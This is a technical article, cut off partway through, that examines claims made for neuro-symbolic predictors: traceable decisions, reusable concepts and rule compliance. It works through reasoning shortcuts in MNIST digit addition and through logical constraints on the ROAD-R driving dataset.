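# Benefits claimed for neuro-symbolic predictors: traceable decisions, reusable concepts and compliance with prior knowledge

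## What neuro-symbolic predictors are and what is claimed for them

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine-learning model with two stages. A neural network recognises named properties of an input, such as "pedestrian" or "red light" in a photograph of a road, and explicit rules then turn those properties into an answer, such as "stop". The design comes from neuro-symbolic AI, a field in which researchers have tried since at least the 1990s to combine neural networks, which learn well from raw data, with symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as logical statements that people can read and write. The field also includes systems that prove theorems or fill gaps in databases of facts. Predictors have the narrower task of choosing labels for an input when people already know that some answers would break a rule.

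Advocates say that people can trace the decisions of such a model to concepts they understand, that engineers can reuse the concepts in new tasks with little loss, and that the outputs respect the rules. These claims are plausible given the design, but how far they hold depends on whether the output called "pedestrian" actually responds to pedestrians, which the design does not guarantee.

### Concepts first, then rules

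Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, explain the design with a simplified driving task. The input is a dashcam image. The model has three concepts, a concept being a discrete, named property of the input: green light, red light and pedestrian. The concept extractor is the neural network that maps the image to a probability for each of them, say 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The inference layer is the part that derives the label, here "stop" or "go", from the concepts. It does so with prior knowledge, meaning logical rules that someone wrote in advance to link concepts and labels. In this task there is one rule: the car must stop if, and only if, there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the concepts are independent, the chance that neither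 is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets a probability of 0.92. (Some related models learn the inference layer's weights from data instead, as in the bird-identification case.)

Neuro-symbolic predictors split the work because nobody can write the traffic rule in terms of pixels. The rule is about pedestrians, and "pedestrian" is a complicated function of the image that has to be learned.

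Engineers can train the extractor on images in which annotators have marked every concept. This is called concept supervision, and it is expensive because the number of judgements grows with both the number of images and the number of concepts. Since the rules connect concepts to labels, engineers can instead use errors in the predicted labels to correct the extractor. Most training therefore uses labels alone, and the concepts become latent variables, which are quantities inside the model that are never checked against annotations. As a result, a model can have high label accuracy, the share of final labels it predicts correctly, but low concept accuracy, the share of concepts it predicts correctly.

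### Four ways to use the rules

**Probabilistic logic.** Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended ProbLog, a programming language in which facts carry probabilities, so that a neural network can supply some of those probabilities. To score a label, the program adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that yield the label under the rules:

p(label | input) = Σ p(concepts | input), over every combination of concepts consistent with the label and the rules

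Training adjusts the network so that this sum rises for the correct label. Twenty yes-or-no concepts give more than a million combinations, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a compact diagram, which it can evaluate by additions and multiplications. The paper gives a small example with the same "or" as the traffic rule. A player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin lands heads. The network receives the coins as inputs, but the only label is a win or a loss. When the network gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the first coin and 0.2 on the second, the program calculates a 0.96 chance of a win. The gradient, the rate at which that chance rises with each probability, is 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second. A game labelled "win" therefore pushes the network eight times as strongly towards heads on the coin it already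 scored as heads, whether or not that score was right.

**A penalty during training.** Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, left the network as it was and added a term to its training objective. The term, which they named semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs, sampled at random according to its own predictions, satisfy the rule. The full objective is then

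existing loss + w × semantic loss

where the weight w sets how much the rule counts. With the concept probabilities from the dashcam image, a "stop" label incurs a penalty of −ln 0.92, about 0.08, and a "go" label one of −ln 0.08, about 2.5. Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, this is the only function that meets a short list of reasonable axioms. One consequence is that two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule always give the same penalty. To make a predictor out of it, Marconato and colleagues let the network output both the concepts and the label and penalise disagreement between them. Semantic loss handles only propositional logic, which deals in fixed true-or-false statements. DeepProbLog also accepts first-order rules, which can range over objects and relations, a difference that *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic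 Systems* (2024) sets out.

**Fuzzy logic.** In the system that Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) describe in *Logic Tensor Networks*, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Their reason is that real categories are often vague and real rules have exceptions. The logical connectives become arithmetic: in the common product version, "a and b" is a × b, and "a or b" is a + b − ab. A rule that should hold for every example becomes a kind of average. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula for truth values u₁ to uₙ:

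truth of "for all" = 1 − (the mean of (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

Two examples that satisfy a rule to degrees 1 and 0.5 score 0.75 with p = 1 and about 0.65 with p = 2, so a larger p gives more weight to the worst violation. Training raises the overall truth of the rules. This avoids the sum over all combinations, but it makes a rule's value depend on how the rule is worded. If "red light" has a value of 0.9, then "red light or red light", which means the same, has a value of 0.99. Marconato and colleagues list this dependence among the drawbacks of fuzzy methods, along with optima that may not correspond to any true-or-false solution of the rules.

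**Abductive learning** trains a network using abduction, which is reasoning from an outcome back to what would explain it. In the procedure described in *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025), the network first predicts the concepts for a training input, and a logical reasoner checks whether these concepts, together with the rules, imply the known label. If they do not, the reasoner lists every set of concepts that would imply it, picks the set closest to the network's prediction, and returns that set to the network as if it were the true annotation. Suppose the label is "stop" and the network found neither a pedestrian nor a red light. The reasoner can propose a pedestrian, a red light or both. Logic alone cannot choose between a pedestrian and a red light, so the choice depends on which the network rated more likely. Only one of the possible sets is correct for any given image, and according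 to the paper, the others are false labels that mislead training.

Three of the four families still use the rules at prediction time. DeepProbLog gives probability zero to any label that would break the rules given the concepts. Abductive learning uses the rules to derive the label from the predicted concepts, which gives the same guarantee. A Logic Tensor Network takes the single most probable set of concepts and picks the label that best satisfies the rules, but the output can still break the rules if those concepts contradict them by themselves. Semantic loss uses the rules only during training, as a penalty, so prediction is one pass through the network, which saves time and memory. But its outputs can be invalid unless training brought the penalty to exactly zero, and Marconato and colleagues warn that even a zero penalty in training may not carry over to new data.

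The choice of family seems to matter much less for the meaning of the concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that probabilistic predictors and semantic loss have the same effect on the underlying network when training reaches the optimum. They also hold that changing the architecture cannot by itself rule out wrongly learned concepts.

### The claims and the arguments for them

Marconato and colleagues credit neuro-symbolic predictors with four benefits: performance, validity, reusability and interpretability. Ordinary neural networks already aim at performance, so the claim there is mainly that adding rules need not reduce it, though sometimes rules improve it. Xu and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits using 100 labelled images, many unlabelled ones, and the single rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. Accuracy was 98.4%, against 78.5% for the same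 network trained on the labelled images alone. On images of clothing, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. With all the labels available, the gain disappeared, and accuracy on the clothing images was 89.8% with the rule and 89.9% without it. These experiments are good evidence that rules can make up for missing labels, but they provide no evidence about intermediate concepts because the rule concerns the labels themselves.

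**Compliance with rules.** A prediction is valid if the predicted output, taken with the predicted concepts, breaks none of the rules. A plain network can learn a safety rule only from examples, and it may fail on inputs unlike those examples. A layer that excludes rule-breaking outputs does so for every input, including those that are out-of-distribution, which means that the inputs, concept combinations or rules differ from those seen in training. Marconato and colleagues consider this essential wherever predictions must meet safety or structural constraints.

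Under that definition, a label only has to follow the rules given the predicted concepts, even if those concepts are wrong. If someone is crossing the road and the model outputs "no pedestrian, no red light, go", the output is valid because it breaks no rule that the inference layer can check. The guarantee covers the step from concepts to label, but someone who hears "the car provably obeys the traffic rules" will probably assume that it also covers the step from road to concepts.

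The original argument for reuse comes from Manhaeve and colleagues, whose task was to add two handwritten digits with only the sum as a label. An ordinary network sorts pairs of images into 19 possible sums, so what it learns about digits is mixed up with what it learns about addition. In DeepProbLog, a rule defines addition and the network has to learn only the digits. If the rule is changed, the same network should work for multi-digit numbers without further training, or, as the paper puts it, for "arbitrary tasks involving digits". Manhaeve and colleagues acknowledge that the digit classifier is not trained directly and that its output is a latent representation.

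Marconato and colleagues make the general claim that a model can reuse its concepts in new situations without much loss of performance because its symbolic parts are modular. They extend this claim to continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks one after another; formal verification, in which engineers try to prove that a model always satisfies some property; and shielding, in which rules block unsafe actions before a system carries them out. All of these uses attach new rules to the extractor without changing it. The argument is sound if the extractor has learned digits, but if it has learned some other code that happens to produce correct sums, the new rules will receive the wrong inputs.

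One benefit claimed for neuro-symbolic predictors is that their decisions can be traced. Most people cannot interpret an ordinary network's internal values, but a neuro-symbolic predictor can display "red light: 0.9" and the rule that led from there to "stop". Badreddine and colleagues similarly say that purely neural models are not comprehensible, while symbolic AI works with symbols that people can read. According to Marconato and colleagues, a user who can inspect the concepts and inference steps can better judge whether the model is reliable and may be able to correct it.

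This claim rests on a more general argument that people need symbols as a shared language with AI systems, both to receive explanations and to give advice. Kambhampati and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, in response to widespread discontent with AI systems that learn their own, inscrutable representations. They argue that the need exists whether or not the system reasons with symbols internally. Highlighted regions of an image, a popular alternative, are not always enough when part of the task knowledge is explicit.

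It is a good argument for having a symbolic interface, but it gives less support to the claim that any particular learned interface is trustworthy. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves warn that the learned link between symbols and data is noisy. The two sides can use the same word for different things, and then they do not share a language.

### How researchers have supported the interpretability claim

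Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, reviewed how the field had argued for trustworthiness. They searched more than 10,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2021 and 2022, first by keyword and then by reading. They kept the 54 papers in which trustworthiness was a central motive and symbolic knowledge played an active part in the system. Of these, 52 were about interpretability, one was about fairness and only one was about safety, even though safety is prominent in the argument for rule compliance.

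The reviewers sorted 34 papers by scope, stage and range, leaving aside methods that learn rules from data. In scope, 18 papers explain individual predictions and 13 explain a model as a whole. In stage, 24 build the explanation into the decision process and 8 produce it afterwards, for a model that remains opaque. In range, 25 offer a method for one type of model and 7 offer a method that works with any. The rest in each count were ambiguous. The division by stage probably matters most here, because an explanation produced afterwards need not match the real reasons for a decision. The reviewers doubt that such work contributes to trust. Neuro-symbolic predictors belong with the 24 that build the explanation in, since the concepts they display are the ones their rules use.

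The review reports that researchers did not often check whether their explanations matched the model's actual decision-making, but it does not count the papers that did. It cites five papers that ran user studies, about a tenth of the interpretability papers if the list is complete, and those studies followed no common standard. Researchers generally assessed the interpretability of their own systems. The review also cites earlier research in which people working with an AI system decided faster but less accurately when it provided explanations, so a user's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence of its quality.

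The sample covers many kinds of neuro-symbolic methods and is now several years old, so it cannot show that predictors in particular are at fault. It does suggest that the claim was based more on design than on measurement. The checks that the reviewers ask for could also miss the most important problem for predictors. If a model's "red light" output activates for pedestrians, the model may stop for a pedestrian and give the false explanation "I stopped for a red light". That explanation would pass a test of faithfulness because it correctly names the internal output that caused the stop, and users might well find it clear and helpful.

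### Grounding and reasoning shortcuts

Grounding is the link between a concept's name and what in the input activates the concept. Badreddine and colleagues use the word more broadly for any assignment of numerical values to symbols, right or wrong. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding of concepts in which the labels are still correct and comply with the rules.

The model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights is an example, since the traffic rule requires a stop in both cases. Marconato and colleagues stress that such shortcuts can arise even when the training labels are free of error, the rules are correct and complete, and every combination of concepts occurs in training. Measuring label accuracy cannot reveal them, because the right and the wrong grounding lead to the same predicted labels. According to the survey, reusability and interpretability both depend on appropriate grounding.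 Validity does not depend on it, because the inference layer works on the predicted concepts regardless of what in the input those concepts respond to.

Eight cases test the claims. Adding handwritten digits, the task behind the original promise of reuse, tests whether correct sums imply correct digits, on which both traceability and reuse depend. Detecting road events under logical rules tests compliance. Deciding whether a car should stop tests traceability where a wrong explanation could be dangerous, and identifying birds tests it in models that have human-annotated concepts but learn their own inference layer. Two cases test reuse. In one, a model applies its concepts to new questions about images. In the other, engineers carry concepts into later tasks, verification and safety shields, which also raises the question of what a compliance guarantee is worth. The seventh case examines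 whether methods for testing, preventing and flagging wrongly learned concepts can rescue traceability and reuse, and how much annotation that would take. The last tests whether pretrained vision-language models, which link images to text and supply concepts without that annotation, provide concepts that match their names any better.

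## Adding handwritten digits

Research on reasoning shortcuts still uses the digit-addition task of Manhaeve and colleagues as a running example. Each input is a pair of images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and the training label gives only the sum of the two digits. With ten digits, 100 pairs and 19 possible sums, the task is small enough to check by hand.

### From two images to a sum

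The DeepProbLog program for this task has two lines. One declares a neural network that takes a single image and returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The other is the rule that if the first image shows N1 and the second shows N2, the sum is N1 + N2. The same network processes both images.

Let a concept vector be one value for every concept, here a pair of digits. DeepProbLog's sum over all the concept vectors that entail a label then becomes

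P(sum = s) = Σ P(first = a) × P(second = b), over all a and b with a + b = s

Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.7 chance of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 5, and the second image a 0.8 chance of being a 4 and 0.2 of being a 2. Two pairs add up to 7. The pair 3 and 4 has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the pair 5 and 2 has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so P(sum = 7) = 0.62. The other possible sums are 9, with probability 0.24, and 5, with probability 0.14.

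If the label is 7, the training loss on this pair is −ln 0.62, about 0.48. The loss falls to zero if the network assigns probability 1 to either 3 and 4 or 5 and 2. As with the two coins, the gradient pushes the network towards the reading it already gives the higher probability, here 3 and 4. If that reading is wrong, only other training pairs, in which the same digits appear with different ones, can correct it.

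### Accuracy and transfer to longer numbers

The first paper on DeepProbLog showed the results for this task only as curves. A longer paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), gives numbers. It compares DeepProbLog with a convolutional network, the usual type for images, which takes both images and picks one of the 19 possible sums.

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Convolutional network |
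|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

The rule helps most when data are scarce, since the convolutional network has to handle 100 combinations of digits while DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart. Results with 300 pairs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Part of the advantage comes from looking at one image at a time, which requires no logic. Manhaeve and colleagues tried a second comparison network that applied the same layers to each image separately. It learned faster than the first and ended up more accurate, but still did worse than DeepProbLog.

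The rule also makes training more robust to bad labels. When the experimenters replaced 60% of the training sums with random numbers from 0 to 18, DeepProbLog reached 92.9% accuracy, against 52.7% for the convolutional network. When they replaced 80%, DeepProbLog reached 46.4% and the network 8.8%, while a version of the DeepProbLog program that included the chance of a random label reached 73.2%.

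The important test of the reuse claim used longer numbers. The digit recogniser trained on single-digit sums was put, without further training, into a program that adds two-digit numbers, and the program got 93.4% of the sums right. A DeepProbLog model trained directly on 15,000 two-digit sums got 95.2%, which *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* reports as no significant difference, and the convolutional network got 60.9% from the same 15,000 examples. The drop from 97.2% on single-digit sums to 93.4% is about what one would expect with four images to recognise instead of two. If errors are independent, 97.2% on pairs means about 98.6% per digit, and four digits at that rate give 94.5%, so the recogniser carried over with almost no loss of accuracy.

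Two-digit addition is a less demanding test of the reuse claim than it looks. It works column by column, so a recogniser could misread digits and still pass if its errors left the sum of each column unchanged. Multiplying the digits would have been a harder test.

### Correct sums from wrong digits

In their survey, Marconato and colleagues reduce the task to two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network can fit these by classifying all four digits correctly. It can also fit them without error by classifying every 2 as a 4, every 3 as a 1, every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

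This is one of many wrong readings. A reading assigns each handwritten digit a value from 0 to 9. The first example requires only that the values for 4 and 5 add up to 9, which ten pairs satisfy. The second requires that the values for 3 and 2 add up to 5, which six pairs satisfy. Together they permit 60 readings, 59 of them wrong.

Adding two more examples to the training set removes all 59 wrong readings, without anyone annotating individual digits. The first, 5 + 5 = 10, means that a 5 has to count as 5. The existing example 4 + 5 = 9 then fixes the value for 4, and six readings remain. The second, 5 + 3 = 8, fixes the value for 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 then fixes the value for 2.

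Missing combinations cause the same problem in real networks. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of predictor on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight of even digits and eight of odd ones. An even pair can have the same sum as an odd pair, as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 do, so a network can give even digits odd values and vice versa. Performance was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many instances of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. The predictor with semantic loss scored 99.3 on sums and 0.2 on digits, the Logic Tensor Network 98.1 and 0.3, and DeepProbLog 85.1 and 0.1. Guessing digits at random would score much higher than 0.2, so these networks must have told the digits apart but consistently given them the wrong values.

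An earlier experiment with DeepProbLog, on a variant of the task, produced a cruder failure. The model receives three images and learns from the fact that the third digit is the sum of the first two. The network quickly learned to call every image 0, which satisfies the addition rule because 0 + 0 = 0 but leaves the network unable to recognise any digits. To prevent this, DeepProbLog's developers added a penalty for giving every image the same answer. With a penalty weight of 2, the network still collapsed; with 4, some runs ended in the right solution and some in a wrong one; with 8, all runs reached the right one.

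### Predicting the sum and the product

One way to rule out wrong readings is to train on the sum and the product together, as Marconato and colleagues propose in their survey. For the same two pairs of images, the labels are now 9 and 20 for the first pair and 5 and 6 for the second. According to the survey, only the intended reading predicts both labels correctly.

The labels in these two examples do not determine how the network reads each digit. Two numbers with sum 9 and product 20 must be 4 and 5, but neither label depends on their order. A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still computes 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 × 4 = 20. Swapping 2 and 3 works the same way. The two swaps are independent, so four readings fit the labels, and three of them are wrong.

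The following table counts the readings of the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 that fit each set of labels.

| Labels in training | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sums of the two pairs | 60 |
| Sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| Sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| Products of the two pairs | 8 |
| Sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sums and products | 4 |
| Sums, products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

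Marconato and colleagues use the "larger" label as an example of a second task that doesn't help enough, and when combined with only the sum label, it does leave 15 readings. But it supplies the information about order that the product lacks, so the sum, product and "larger" labels together leave only the correct reading.

Joint training on sums and products has nevertheless worked in practice. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues used three pairs of digits instead of two. All three predictors had a digit F1 of 0.0 when trained on sums alone. Their scores were between 37.6 and 78.1 with products alone, and between 98.3 and 99.8 with both. A third pair can rule out the swaps if it shares digits with the others. In the toy example, adding the pair 5 and 3 (sum 8, product 15) would determine all four digits. Joint training is therefore a good proposal, but its success depends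 on which pairs are in the training set as well as on the tasks.

### Counting the wrong mappings

One can count shortcuts for a task before training any network. Let g be the true concept vector of an input and α(g) the vector that the model predicts for it. Let β be the rule that turns a concept vector into a label. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of mappings α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

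The subtraction excludes the correct mapping, the one that leaves every vector unchanged. (Marconato and colleagues first proved the formula in 2023 without the subtraction, so their count is always at least one.) The formula covers deterministic shortcuts, in which a given true vector always leads to the same predicted vector.

A smaller task than addition shows how shortcuts arise. The input is two bits and the label is their XOR, so (0,0) and (1,1) have the label 0, while (0,1) and (1,0) have the label 1. If the extractor processes both bits together and can learn any mapping, it can map each of the four vectors to either of the two vectors with the same label. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mappings, and 15 of them are shortcuts, even though the training data contain every possible input.

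Now suppose that one extractor processes each bit separately. It has only four options: keep the bits, flip them, call everything 0, or call everything 1. The last two give the wrong label when the bits differ. Flipping both bits leaves their XOR unchanged, so exactly one shortcut remains.

Each label multiplies the number of possible mappings by M to the power M, where M is the number of concept vectors that lead to it. In digit addition, ten pairs of digits sum to 9, nine each to 8 and 10, and so on down to one each for 0 and 18. Multiplying the factors for all 19 sums gives more than 10⁷⁸ mappings for an extractor that sees both images together and can learn any mapping. One of these mappings swaps the left and right digits. If the same extractor instead processes each image separately and the training data contain all pairs, there are no shortcuts.

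Whether a shortcut exists depends on the rule as well as the extractor. If the label for two bits a and b were 2a + b instead of their XOR, the four vectors would have four different labels, and even an unrestricted extractor would have no shortcut.

These counts measure how many wrong solutions exist, not how often training finds one. Marconato and colleagues tested this on data with every combination of concepts. For each type of predictor, they trained networks until 30 had nearly optimal likelihood on the labels, then checked the concepts those networks had learned. With unrestricted extractors, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those using semantic loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks learned a shortcut on digit addition, and every model did on the XOR of three bits. When they made each predicted concept depend only on its own part of the input, the rate fell to zero for both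 tasks and all three predictors. More data would not have helped the unrestricted models, because the data already included every combination.

An earlier experiment in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* gives a rough idea of which solutions training reaches. Each input was an image of two coins, and the label was whether they showed the same side or different sides. Each of two networks had to identify one coin's side. Besides the intended solution, there were three others: the networks could swap the coins, swap the names "heads" and "tails", or do both. Out of 100 runs without further annotation, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found one of the others. The intended solution therefore made up a quarter of the successful runs, as if training had picked one of the four at random. With ten examples that also gave the side of one coin, 92% of runs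 found the intended solution.

Deterministic shortcuts are the same for all families of predictor, because a concept vector predicted with certainty leads to the same label in each. Other shortcuts mix several mappings. An extractor that looks at a 4 and a 5 could assign probability 0.5 to the pair (4, 5) and 0.5 to the pair (3, 6), and the sum would still be 9 with certainty. DeepProbLog cannot represent this mixture if it predicts the two digits independently, because it would also give some probability to the pairs (4, 6) and (3, 5), whose sums are 10 and 8.

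### When correct labels guarantee correct concepts

If the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero, one would like to conclude that a model with perfect labels has the right concepts. The identifiability theorem, which Marconato and colleagues set out in their survey, allows this conclusion under several assumptions:

- The true concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the label, and the labels follow the rules.
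- Each input has one definite concept vector, with no ambiguous images.
- Each concept vector has exactly one label.
- The inference layer applies the rules correctly whenever the concepts are certain.
- Hedging does not pay: if two concept vectors lead to different labels, a mixture of them always gives its best label a lower probability than the more confident of the two vectors would alone.

The last condition, extremality, excludes mixed shortcuts. In digit addition, a model that splits its probability between (0, 1) and (0, 2) also splits it between the sums 1 and 2, so neither sum can reach a probability of one. DeepProbLog and semantic loss satisfy the condition, as do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators. When all the assumptions hold and the count is zero, any model that maximizes the likelihood of the labels has recovered the true concepts.

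The zero count is usually the hardest of these assumptions to meet. The theorem also describes an ideal optimum reached with unlimited data, so it does not show how far the concepts of a model with 97% label accuracy may be from the truth. That requires a bound relating label errors to concept errors.

With an unrestricted extractor, no such bound exists for most tasks, according to a theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024) that Marconato and colleagues present. The theorem uses the average number of concept vectors that a label rules out. In digit addition, a label that fully determined the digits would rule out 99 of the 100 pairs. The sum 0 does so, but the sum 9 rules out only 90, and the average is 93.3 if all pairs are equally likely. Whenever the average is below its maximum, some extractor has zero risk on the labels and unlimited risk on the concepts, where risk is the average of −ln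 p and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For example, a model that is certain of 3 and 6 when the images show 4 and 5 has p = 1 for the sum and p = 0 for the digits. One such mistake makes the concept risk infinite, so an infinite risk does not require many mistakes. The theorem also proves only that a bad extractor exists. It does not show whether training will produce one, and the 96.7% above is better evidence on that question.

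The situation improves if a single extractor processes each image separately. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang et al., 2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the rule for learning the concepts from labels in this setting. The condition is called M-unambiguity, where M is the number of images in an example. A rule is M-unambiguous if, when all M images show the same concept value, changing that value to any other in all of them always changes the label. Sums meet the condition, because two copies of a digit d add up to 2d, which is different for every d. The XOR of two bits does not, because (0,0) and (1,1) have the same label. The XOR of three bits does, because three zeros give 0 and three ones give 1. This is consistent with the absence of shortcuts in the experiment with restricted extractors.

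The condition is necessary because Wang and colleagues want learning to succeed for every distribution of images, including the extreme case where the same image always appears. The learner then sees only repeated concepts, and if two values give the same label when repeated, it cannot use the data to tell them apart.

To see roughly why it is also sufficient, suppose that the network mistakes a 4 for a 3 in a fraction e of cases. When two 4s appear together, it makes the mistake on both about e² of the time, and the sum comes out as 6 instead of 8. Concept errors must therefore leave a trace in the labels, though possibly a faint one. The resulting bound, as Marconato and colleagues state it for k images, is

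concept error ≤ a constant × (label error)^(1/k), as the label error approaches zero

With two images, a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error on the order of 10%, depending on the constant. The number of training examples the theorem requires grows roughly as 1/ε^k, where ε is the acceptable concept error and k is the number of images. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many examples with two images and sixteen times as many with four. The theorem also assumes that some network of the chosen type makes no label errors, that networks of this type have limited capacity, and that training reaches zero error on the training set. If the rule is ambiguous, however, a model can predict every label correctly and still get every concept wrong, for example by flipping both bits in XOR.

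The guarantee also needs identical concepts to occur together in the data. The toy set of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 never pairs a digit with itself, so a shared extractor can fit it with any of 59 wrong readings, even though the rule is unambiguous. If each image is drawn independently, every digit that occurs will sometimes be paired with itself, and the ten sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 are enough to determine all ten digits. This protection can disappear if someone selects the pairs, as in the experiment with 16 of them.

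Full digit addition is therefore safe if the extractor is shared and the training data include all the pairs. DeepProbLog's original set-up used a shared extractor, and with 30,000 training pairs, the doubles would be missing only if someone had removed them. Its developers were probably right to be confident in its digit recogniser, but because of the architecture and the data, neither of which makes a predictor neuro-symbolic.

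### Which benefits survive a shortcut

The toy model that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 supports the survey's distinction between benefits that depend on grounding and those that do not, with a qualification about accuracy.

Given new images of a 4 and a 5, the model still answers 9, so its labels for familiar combinations are as accurate as a correct model's. Given a 4 and a 3, however, it computes 3 + 1 and answers 4 instead of 7. The model is accurate only on combinations that the training data covered or for which its errors happen to cancel. If the training data are exhaustive, as in the XOR task, the labels stay correct for every combination.

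Predictors that apply the rule when they make a prediction always give valid answers, even when they misread the digits. If a predictor reads the digits as 3 and 1, its answer of 4 is valid because 3 + 1 = 4, whatever the handwritten digits actually are. This guarantee is of little use to someone who needs the correct sum, but it is useful when outputs must be consistent with each other, for example because another program will reject an inconsistent record.

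Reusing learned concepts causes errors when a new rule depends on distinctions that the old one ignored. If an engineer attaches a multiplication rule to the toy model, it will read a 4 and a 5 as 3 and 6 and return 18 instead of 20. A model that flips both bits in XOR would still correctly determine whether the bits are equal, but not whether at least one of them is 1, because it would return yes for two zeros and no for two ones. An engineer who cannot see which shortcut a model has learned cannot tell in advance whether a new rule will work. The same problem arises when a model learns several digit tasks in sequence.

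Interpretability suffers even on the training data. To explain the answer 9, the toy model displays 3 and 6. Anyone who looks at the images will notice the mistake, but someone who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong with 3 + 6 = 9. How serious this is depends on the kind of shortcut. If a model has only swapped two values, it still tells them apart, so someone can compare a few predictions with the images and rename the outputs, which repairs both the explanations and the reuse. Renaming can't repair the network that calls every digit 0, because its outputs don't distinguish one digit from another.

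## Detecting road events under logical rules

In road-event detection, unlike digit addition, annotators have marked every label that the rules mention. A detector learns what a red light looks like directly from labelled examples, so reasoning shortcuts are much less of a concern. The task mainly tests whether rules make outputs more reliable when the labels already have the right meaning.

### The ROAD-R dataset

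*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds logical rules to ROAD, an existing dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. ROAD's annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights, frame by frame, and gave each box some of 41 labels. Ten labels name an agent, such as "pedestrian" or "bus", 19 name an action or state, such as "turn left" or "red traffic light", and 12 name a location, such as "pavement".

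Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from occurring together. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives two examples: a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left. In another 27, one label requires another, or at least one of several others. For example, anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The last two require every box to have an agent and every agent other than a traffic light to have a location. Together, the rules permit 4,985,868 combinations of labels out of about 2.2 trillion, or one in 440,000.

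Giunchiglia and colleagues first trained six video detectors without the rules. Each detector gives every label a score between 0 and 1 and outputs the labels whose scores exceed a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9, 99% did. All six detectors sometimes labelled the same traffic light both red and green. RCGRU, the most accurate of the six at the usual setting, broke more rules than C2D, the least accurate, so better detectors were not necessarily more compliant.

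These rates probably overstate how often the detectors predicted impossible combinations of labels, because many of the violations may be missing labels. A box with no labels above the threshold breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require an agent and a location. Most predictions broke about two rules, and violations were most common at the highest threshold, where empty predictions are most likely.

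### A penalty and a guarantee on one traffic light

Suppose a detector gives "red light" a score of 0.6 and "green light" a score of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, it outputs both, which the rules forbid. If the scores are independent probabilities, the four possible combinations have the probabilities in the middle column.

| Combination | Without the rule | After removing "both" |
|---|---|---|
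| Red only | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Green only | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0 |

Semantic loss turns the rule into a training penalty. For a red score of 0.6 and a green score of 0.55, whose product is 0.33, the penalty is −ln(1 − 0.33), or about 0.40. It pushes both scores down, the green slightly harder (a gradient of 0.90 against 0.82) because each score's gradient is proportional to the other score. If the image shows a red light, the annotation also pushes the red score up. The penalty reaches zero only when one of the scores does. After training, the network can still produce 0.6 and 0.55 for a new image and output both labels.

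The alternative is a layer that sets the probability of "both" to zero and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.67. "Red only" then has probability 0.27/0.67, which by coincidence is also about 0.40. The layer outputs the most probable combination, here "red only", and can never output both labels, whatever scores it receives.

The penalty trains the network to raise the total probability of the permitted combinations, here 0.67. The layer instead divides by that total, so training with it does little to discourage the network from giving probability to forbidden combinations before the layer corrects its output. An engineer who later removed the layer to save time should expect violations to return.

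### What the rules changed on ROAD-R

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried a penalty, a guarantee and combinations of the two. Their penalty used fuzzy logic instead of semantic loss:

penalty = α × Σ (1 − truth of the rule), summed over all 243 rules

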